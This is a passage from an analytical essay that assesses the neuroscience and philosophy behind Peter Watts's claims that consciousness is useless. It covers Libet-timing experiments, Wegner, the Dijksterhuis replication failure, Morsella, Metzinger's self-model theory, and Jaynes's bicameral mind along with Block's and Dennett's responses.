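The reported time of the urge depends partly on things that happen after it. William Banks and Eve Isham had people press a silent button, then played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later to suggest when the press had happened. When the beep came later, people reported deciding later. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation 200 milliseconds after a movement shifted the reported time of the urge slightly earlier. The stimulation came too late to change the urge itself, so people must be working out its time at least partly in retrospect.

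Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett used another method and estimated a much earlier time for the intention. They played tones at random times and told people to cancel a movement if they were already thinking about making it when a tone sounded. From the tones that stopped people, they estimated that the intention was available about 1.4 seconds before movement, still later than the readiness potential, which began at about 2.2 seconds. In their review, Triggiani and colleagues conclude that the time of conscious intention is "still elusive". Schurger, Maoz and Hallett co-wrote the review, so it is not a neutral assessment of their own work, but the effects of the beep and the magnetic pulse are hard to explain if people simply read the time of an urge off the clock.

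### Wegner on the feeling of will

Doubts about the clock weaken Libet's case but strengthen Daniel Wegner's. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, one of Watts's two main sources, Wegner argued that the feeling of having willed an action is an inference. People feel they caused an action when a matching thought comes just before it and no other cause is obvious.

In an experiment Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published in 1999, two people moved a cursor together over a board of small pictures. One of them secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture. The other person was more inclined to say they had meant to stop there if they had heard the picture's name over headphones one to five seconds before the stop than if they had heard it 30 seconds before or just afterwards.

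Brain stimulation can separate the feeling of moving from the movement itself. Triggiani and colleagues describe operations in which surgeons stimulated the parietal cortex of awake patients, who then believed they had moved although their muscles had not. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex instead, patients moved but denied that they had.

Watts reports Wegner fairly, and Wegner's evidence supports Watts's case better than Libet's does. It shows that people can be wrong about whether they caused an action, but not that they usually are, just as visual illusions don't show that people usually see wrongly. The feeling of having willed something is also only one conscious experience among many. Someone could be mistaken about having chosen to stop on a picture and still need to see the picture consciously to talk about it.

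### The gatekeeper in the cingulate cortex

Watts cites three papers for his "gatekeeper" in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. None of them describes anything that keeps the conscious self from interfering.

John Kerns and colleagues (2004) scanned people doing the Stroop task, in which they name the ink colour of a word that spells out a different colour. When the anterior cingulate responded strongly to this conflict, the prefrontal cortex tended to be more active on the next trial and people handled the conflict better. The region seems to bring in more deliberate control, whereas the gatekeeper Watts describes would keep it out. Matsumoto and Tanaka's paper is a short commentary on this study in the same issue of *Science*. Watts also cites the commentary for his statement that self-awareness is slow and expensive, though it is about control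 over competing responses.

Steven Petersen and colleagues (1998) compared brain activity before and after practice. When people first had to think of a verb to go with a noun, the anterior cingulate was among the active regions. With practice, activity shifted away from it. A gatekeeper that protected routines from interference ought to be active once the routine is running, but this region became less active then. The paper does support the more modest idea that the brain handles practised tasks differently from new ones, so Watts could have cited it for his words about routine conditions and left out the gatekeeper.

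### Choosing while distracted

The experiments Watts added at copy-editing bear on claim 3 because they seemed to show that conscious thought makes decisions worse. In *On Making the Right Choice* (2006), Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues gave people descriptions of four imaginary cars. Of the best car's features, 75% were good, compared with 25% of the worst car's. Some people read four features for each car and others read twelve. Half then thought about the choice for four minutes, while the rest solved anagrams. With four features, the people who had thought about the choice did somewhat better. With twelve, about 60% of those who had solved anagrams picked the best car, compared with only about a quarter of those who had thought about it, which is no better than guessing.

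Watts accurately reports this as a finding about complex decisions. He also quotes one of the researchers saying that humans at some point started to decide consciously, "and we're not very good at it". That claim is much broader than the evidence, which came from four groups of about 20 people choosing between hypothetical cars.

Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested the effect on 399 people under the conditions its supporters considered best and found no reliable advantage for distraction. They also pooled the earlier experiments and found that the positive results came from studies too small to be dependable.

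In *False Prophecy*, Watts objected that a significant result has "already taken sample size into account". That is true of a study considered alone, but not of a literature in which positive results are easier to publish. With 20 people in each group and about half of them choosing correctly, a difference has to reach roughly 31 percentage points to be significant. Small studies that reach that threshold will report a large advantage even if the real one is tiny or zero, and those that don't may never be published.

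Watts also noted that the distracted group in the new study did 5% better, though not significantly. He concluded that, at most, nonconscious decisions are as good as conscious ones and that consciousness "confers no advantage". This does not follow from a null result. Suppose the 399 people were split evenly, about half chose correctly, and the 5% means percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 5 points worse for the distracted group to 15 points better, which is consistent with a modest advantage for either group. To show that distraction is no worse, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a disadvantage matters and then rule it out.

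Even a perfect tie between the groups would be little evidence about consciousness, because everyone in these experiments was conscious. The distracted people had read the descriptions attentively before they started the anagrams. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggested that both groups may have made up their minds quickly and subconsciously while reading, so that the four minutes made no difference. Watts called this self-defeating, since it would make conscious analysis irrelevant in either case. He has a point about the four minutes, but if people decided while consciously reading the list, the result doesn't show that they could have decided without being conscious of it.

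### Morsella and conflicting commands

Morsella's theory of conflicting muscle commands, which dates from 2005 and which Watts publicised in 2009, does give consciousness a specific job. It concerns only the skeletal muscles, the ones people can move at will. As Watts explains in *PRISMs, Gom Jabbars, and Consciousness*, Morsella reached it by elimination. Movement alone does not require consciousness, because people snatch a hand off a hot stove before they feel anything. Conflict alone does not either. If a speaker's lips form "ga" while the sound is "ba", listeners hear something in between without noticing a clash. (Watts says they hear "ga"; the usual report is "da".)

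That leaves conflict over what to do. Someone carrying a scorching plate to the table wants both to drop it and to save the dinner, and is acutely conscious of both impulses. Someone trapped under ice needs to breathe in but must not. Morsella proposes that the brain's systems for feeding, avoiding injury and so on mostly work separately and unconsciously, and that consciousness lets them influence one another when they would move the muscles in different ways. It stays on even when there is no conflict, as a pool filter keeps running when the water is clean, because that is simpler than switching it on and off.

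Watts also concluded that consciousness increases with conflict, so that people are most conscious when in "excruciating conflict" with themselves. This is his own extrapolation, and it fits poorly with the pool filter. A reader of the post raised a harder objection, that the brain might settle the conflict unconsciously and the experience might be only an after-effect. The examples cannot rule this out, because they show only that consciousness accompanies such conflicts.

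Morsella concedes that a nonconscious system could do the same work, which is compatible with claim 1, but he also holds that human evolution did not take that route. If he is right, claim 2 is false, because consciousness is how people manage to hold on to the plate. Libet's task would also be a poor way to study what consciousness does, because a student with no reason to flick a wrist now rather than a second later has almost no conflict to resolve, except when an urge comes and the student decides to hold back.

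## Metzinger's self-model and Jaynes's bicameral mind

*Being No One* is the book on the mind Watts admires most, and he writes in the Notes that he first came across many of the novel's syndromes there. Its thesis is that nobody has ever had a self. Metzinger also thinks consciousness is useful, so his position is not simply a stronger version of claim 2, though it may sound like one.

### How an organism comes to experience a self

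Metzinger's *Précis* (2005) summarises his theory that the brain builds a single model of the world and that information becomes conscious by entering it. Many processes can then use that information at once. Someone who sees a red book can look at it more closely, remember another like it, talk about its colour or reach for it. The model also has a built-in present, because people experience everything as happening now.

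The brain cannot recognise this model as a model. Attention has no access to the earlier processing that produced it, so a person looking at the book feels in direct contact with the book. Metzinger calls this property transparency. The model is rather like a clean window, which people look through without noticing the glass. A system with such a model is already conscious, since a world is present to it, but it has no point of view within that world. Metzinger calls this state "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness".

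A self appears when the model of the world contains a model of the organism, including its body, moods and thoughts. The organism cannot recognise this as a model either, so it takes the model to be itself. The brain can then represent how the organism relates to other things, as in "I am someone looking at this book", which gives experience a first-person perspective.

Metzinger concludes that selves do not exist. The organism exists, and so does its self-model, which is a process in the brain, but there is no lasting inner owner of experiences.

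### A phantom arm and a rubber hand

The self-model includes a person's felt sense of their body, which researchers can manipulate. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, illustrates this with a case he also used in the book. Philip, a patient of the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran, had lost his left arm but still felt it, frozen in an awkward position. Ramachandran stood a mirror in a box and had Philip put his right hand on one side and imagine the phantom on the other. In the mirror, his right hand looked like a left hand. When Philip tried to move both hands together, he felt the phantom move, and when he shut his eyes, it froze again.

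According to Metzinger, the brain monitors the commands it sends to the muscles. After some amputations nothing contradicts those commands, so the brain's model shows the missing arm moving. If the arm was paralysed before the amputation, or if the brain has gone too long without confirmation that the arm moved, the model may show an arm that won't move. The mirror supplied the missing confirmation. Philip knew he was looking at a reflection but still felt the arm move, as one would expect if people cannot experience the self-model as a model.

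The rubber-hand illusion does something similar to healthy people. An experimenter hides the participant's hand, places a rubber one in view, and strokes both with brushes. If the strokes are simultaneous, many people say they feel the touch on the rubber hand and that it seems to be theirs. In 2004 Henrik Ehrsson, Charles Spence and Richard Passingham, whose paper Watts cites, tried this with people in a brain scanner. Activity in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, increased with the reported feeling of ownership.

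Researchers disagree about how much of the illusion comes from suggestion. In 2020 Peter Lush described the procedure to people who had not been through it and asked what they would expect to feel. Their answers resembled the usual results, so participants in earlier experiments may have been meeting expectations. He and his colleagues also found that people who respond strongly to hypnotic suggestion report a stronger illusion. Ehrsson and others reanalysed those data and replied that suggestibility did not predict how much stronger the illusion was with strokes in time than with strokes out of time, which is the usual measure. Lush and his colleagues object that people expect a weaker illusion from out-of-time strokes, so the comparison does not remove the effect of expectation.

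The implications for Metzinger depend largely on what suggestion does. If people only say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, their answers are poor evidence about experience. If suggestion makes them really feel that the hand is theirs, the brain is still constructing that sense of ownership, partly from expectation. Neither possibility would show that consciousness has no function or is harmful.

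### The world-zero hypothesis

Watts says Metzinger's "World-zero" hypothesis explains the sense of self and why certain cognitive systems would produce "such an illusory first-person narrator". That is a fair description of the self-model theory, but Watts gives it the wrong name. In *Being No One*, the world-zero hypothesis concerns planning. An animal that plans has to imagine situations that don't exist, such as being on the other side of a river. It needs one model that it treats as the actual world, or world zero, so that it can compare imagined situations with that model and not mistake them for reality. Transparency makes this possible, because the actual world seems simply real while a plan seems like something one is thinking.

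Watts had not read the whole book and may have merged two of its ideas. The mistake matters because the hypothesis he singles out for praise gives consciousness a function. The *Précis* does not use the name "world-zero", but in it Metzinger argues that a system can react more flexibly when more of its information is conscious, because many specialised processes can use that information directly. Such flexibility is a large part of intelligence.

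By 2008 Metzinger was describing the self-model as a weapon in a "cognitive arms race". He held that an organism needs it to control its body as a whole, and that it made empathy and cooperation possible. Metzinger would partly agree with Watts that an animal can track the intentions of others without self-reflection, since he thinks some of this tracking happens in an unconscious part of the self-model. But he would still say that the animal needs a self-model to do it.

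Closer To Truth's *Metzinger's No-Self Representational Theory of Subjectivity* quotes a 2016 work in which Metzinger and the psychologist Chris Frith said that consciousness has a causal role "rather than being an epiphenomenon", or by-product. The article presents this as a starting assumption, so it isn't independent evidence against claim 2. Watts could reply that making information widely available produces all the effects and that experience only accompanies it. But on Metzinger's theory, experience consists in representing information in this way. If he is right, the scramblers may be conscious, because creatures that plan as well as they do would presumably need a model of the actual world too.

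Watts's standards have also become stricter. He told Knych's group that theories in which brain processes compete for a central stage are "a shell game", because they describe computation without explaining why any of it is experienced. Metzinger's requirement that conscious information be widely available refines the best-known theory of this kind, by the psychologist Bernard Baars. In the Notes, Watts praised Metzinger for facing the question that other writers avoid, but his newer complaint seems to apply to Metzinger too.

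### Experience without a self

Even if Metzinger had proposed no function for consciousness, the absence of a self would not make experience useless. A "you are here" dot helps travellers use a map even though the dot is not itself a traveller.

Metzinger's later work further separates experience from the self. His list of publications at the University of Mainz includes a 2021 questionnaire on "pure awareness" in meditators, and Wikipedia's *Thomas Metzinger* describes his 2024 book, *The Elephant and the Blind*, as a compilation of research on meditation. Some meditators report being awake and aware with no sense of being anyone. If they are right, a creature could have experiences without a self-model. Watts's arguments that self-awareness has drawbacks may therefore not count against consciousness itself.

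The philosopher Dan Zahavi objected in 2005 that Metzinger had disproved only a permanent self behind experience, which few people still believe in. Zahavi defends a more modest self. When someone tastes coffee, the taste is present to that person in a way that it isn't to anyone else. Zahavi considers this first-personal quality the most basic form of self, and real even if the experience has no separate owner.

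Metzinger accepts that people experience being a self, but denies that this is evidence that a self exists, just as a dream of falling is not evidence of a cliff. Much of his disagreement with Zahavi is over what to call a self. They also disagree about whether every experience has the quality Zahavi describes, and Metzinger can cite the meditators as evidence that some do not. But the meditators describe the experience from memory, and Zahavi can ask how they could remember an experience that had not been theirs.

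### What Jaynes meant by consciousness

Jaynes also distinguishes perceiving from reflecting on oneself, but he reserves the word "consciousness" for something close to reflection. He came to the subject through animal learning. In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (Jaynes, 1976), he recalls trying more than a thousand times to train a mimosa plant to respond to light, then running single-celled animals through a maze cut in wax. He had assumed that anything that could learn must be conscious, but later decided that this made no sense.

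Jaynes's 1983 lecture *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind* describes consciousness as an imagined inner space that people build out of metaphors. They "see" a solution or "approach" a problem, and by talking this way they come to imagine a place where the seeing happens. An "analog 'I'", a stand-in for the body, moves about in this space and fits events into a story. People asked to remember a swim, for instance, often picture themselves from above, a view they never had.

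Jaynes argues that people can do a great deal without this inner space. A beheaded cockroach's leg can learn a conditioned response, and people who notice how they are being conditioned may stop responding. Within about 20 tries, most people can learn to toss a coin from each hand and catch each coin in the opposite hand, without consciously working out the movements. In the experiment Jaynes emphasizes most, from 1901, Karl Marbe asked his professors, who were practised at introspection, to say which of two identical-looking weights was heavier. They were aware of the weights and the question, but could find no conscious act of judging. Jaynes concludes that people consciously set up a problem and the nervous system then supplies the answer.

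This is persuasive as an argument about introspection, but it supports Watts's case less than it seems to. Marbe's professors could feel the weights, so the experiment shows that one step in a judgement may be unconscious, not that a creature with no experience could make the judgement. Jaynes also argues that if perception required consciousness, white blood cells would have to be conscious, because they sense bacteria. This doesn't follow, because seeing red could involve experience even if some responses to chemicals do not.

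Jaynes does not always keep to his narrow meaning, either. In the introduction to his book, he sets out to explain an inner experience that includes colours, smells and toothaches, even though a toothache can hurt without an analog "I".

Jaynes also rejects claim 2. He objects to Huxley's theory that consciousness is a helpless spectator by asking why it would then exist at all, and he says that consciousness lets people take short cuts and make better decisions. He therefore supports Watts only on claim 1, and only for consciousness as Jaynes defines it.

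### The voices of the gods

A reader can accept Jaynes's account of introspection without accepting his historical theory. He proposes that people once acted from habit until they faced a new decision. The stress then made them hallucinate a voice, which they took for a god or ruler and obeyed. Jaynes suggests that this way of life arose with farming towns around 9000 BC, because people who heard the chief's orders in their heads would follow them when he was absent.

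In Mesopotamia the bicameral mind broke down from about 1400 BC. Jaynes blames overpopulation, migration and natural disasters, as well as writing, since people can turn away from a tablet but not from a voice in their heads. Consciousness developed as the voices failed. If he is right, this counts against claim 3, because consciousness spread when life had become too complicated for people to manage without it.

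Jaynes's main evidence from Greece is the *Iliad*. He says nobody in its oldest parts reflects or deliberates, and the gods make every important decision. But in the first book Achilles is already debating whether to kill Agamemnon when Athena arrives, and she asks him to hold back "if" he will obey her. Jaynes grants many exceptions and explains them by saying that poets and editors added to the text for centuries. They did, but if he can set aside awkward passages as late, it is hard to see what could count against his claim. The poets may also have preferred to show gods arguing with heroes rather than heroes thinking.

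Jaynes's biblical evidence has a similar weakness. He compares the book of Amos (about 800 BC), in which the prophet delivers the words of God, with Ecclesiastes (about 200 BC), in which the speaker reflects on wisdom and time. But one is prophecy and the other is philosophy, so they would probably differ in this way even if people's minds had not changed. He also quotes a Babylonian poem whose speaker complains that his god has abandoned him. Jaynes takes this to mean that the voices had stopped, but people who have never heard voices can also feel abandoned by a god.

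Jaynes located the source of the voices in the right hemisphere. SF Encyclopedia calls the neurological side of the theory "fatally flawed", which is perhaps too sweeping. In 2008 Iris Sommer and colleagues scanned 24 patients while they were hearing voices and found the most activity in a right-hemisphere counterpart of a speech area. But when Renaud Jardri and colleagues pooled several studies in 2011, they found activity on both sides. In any case, a scan of a modern patient cannot show how people made decisions in the Bronze Age. Neither can the survey Jaynes cites, in which about half of respondents had heard a voice at some time. It makes the hallucinations more plausible, but not the claim that everyone obeyed them.

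Jaynes still has supporters. The Julian Jaynes Society's *Summary of Evidence for the Bicameral Mind Theory*, updated in 2026, lists evidence from many fields alongside alternative interpretations.

### Block's objection and Dennett's defence

Ned Block, who later imagined superblindsight, reviewed Jaynes's book in 1981. He argued that even if Jaynes had all the history right, he would have shown only that the concept of consciousness appeared around 1400 BC. People could have been conscious before then, just as gravity existed before Newton had a concept of it.

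Dennett replies in *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology* that some things cannot exist before people have the concept of them. Nobody could play baseball or spend money without the concepts of baseball and money. Lions do nothing wrong when they kill wildebeest, because animals with no idea of right and wrong have no morality. Dennett thinks consciousness in Jaynes's sense also depends on concepts. Once people had the right ones, they could organise their thoughts in a way they couldn't before, much as new software lets an old computer do new things.

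Dennett's reply works reasonably well for the inner narrator, since a person may need some concept of a mind to tell a story about their own. It does not work for pain, which hurts even someone who has no concept of it. His defense of Jaynes therefore succeeds only if the theory is about something like self-awareness rather than subjective experience.

Dennett is also willing to give up much of the theory. He would most like to discard the hallucinations, and he calls the link to brain structure its "most dispensable" part. Later readers have also accepted only parts of Jaynes's book. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) recommends treating it as a history of theory of mind, people's intuitive picture of how minds work, and dropping its claims about the origin of consciousness and the breakdown of the bicameral mind. The web page *Julian Jaynes* (1997) praises the first part of the book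 for its insight into what consciousness is and calls the rest "rather bizarre". In *Thomas Forster Tries to Understand Julian Jaynes* (2016), Forster recalls the philosopher Peter Lipton joking that everyone finds two good ideas in the book but no two people agree on which they are.

### Jaynes in Watts's work

Watts and Jaynes share the idea that creatures without consciousness might speak and solve problems. Readers have noticed the resemblance, and one listed *Blindsight* and *Echopraxia* as related reading in a 2015 MetaFilter discussion of Jaynes. There is little direct evidence that Jaynes influenced Watts.

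The topic list for Watts's appearance on Auticulture's podcast, *Liminalist # 25.5*, includes Jaynes, but it doesn't record who brought him up or what Watts thought of him. *Echopraxia* features a Bicameral Order, which Strange Horizons describes as a reclusive religious group whose members believe in God and speak in tongues. The name is probably an allusion to Jaynes, which fits SF Encyclopedia's view that the sequel draws on him more than *Blindsight* does, but it doesn't show that Watts accepted Jaynes's theory.

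Watts draws on different research to explain the idea behind the sequel's title. Echopraxia is a condition in which people cannot help copying movements they see. In his blog post *When Mirror Neurons Go Bad*, Watts attributes it to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person does something and when they watch someone else do it. He imagines people with the condition forming a network that could act without regard to what any of them wanted. Watts doesn't mention Jaynes in the post, though the idea is a little like obeying a voice one cannot refuse. The novel's closing essay argues against free will on the grounds that "Neurons do not fire themselves," as quoted in Wikipedia's *Echopraxia (novel)*, an argument that doesn't depend on hallucinated voices.
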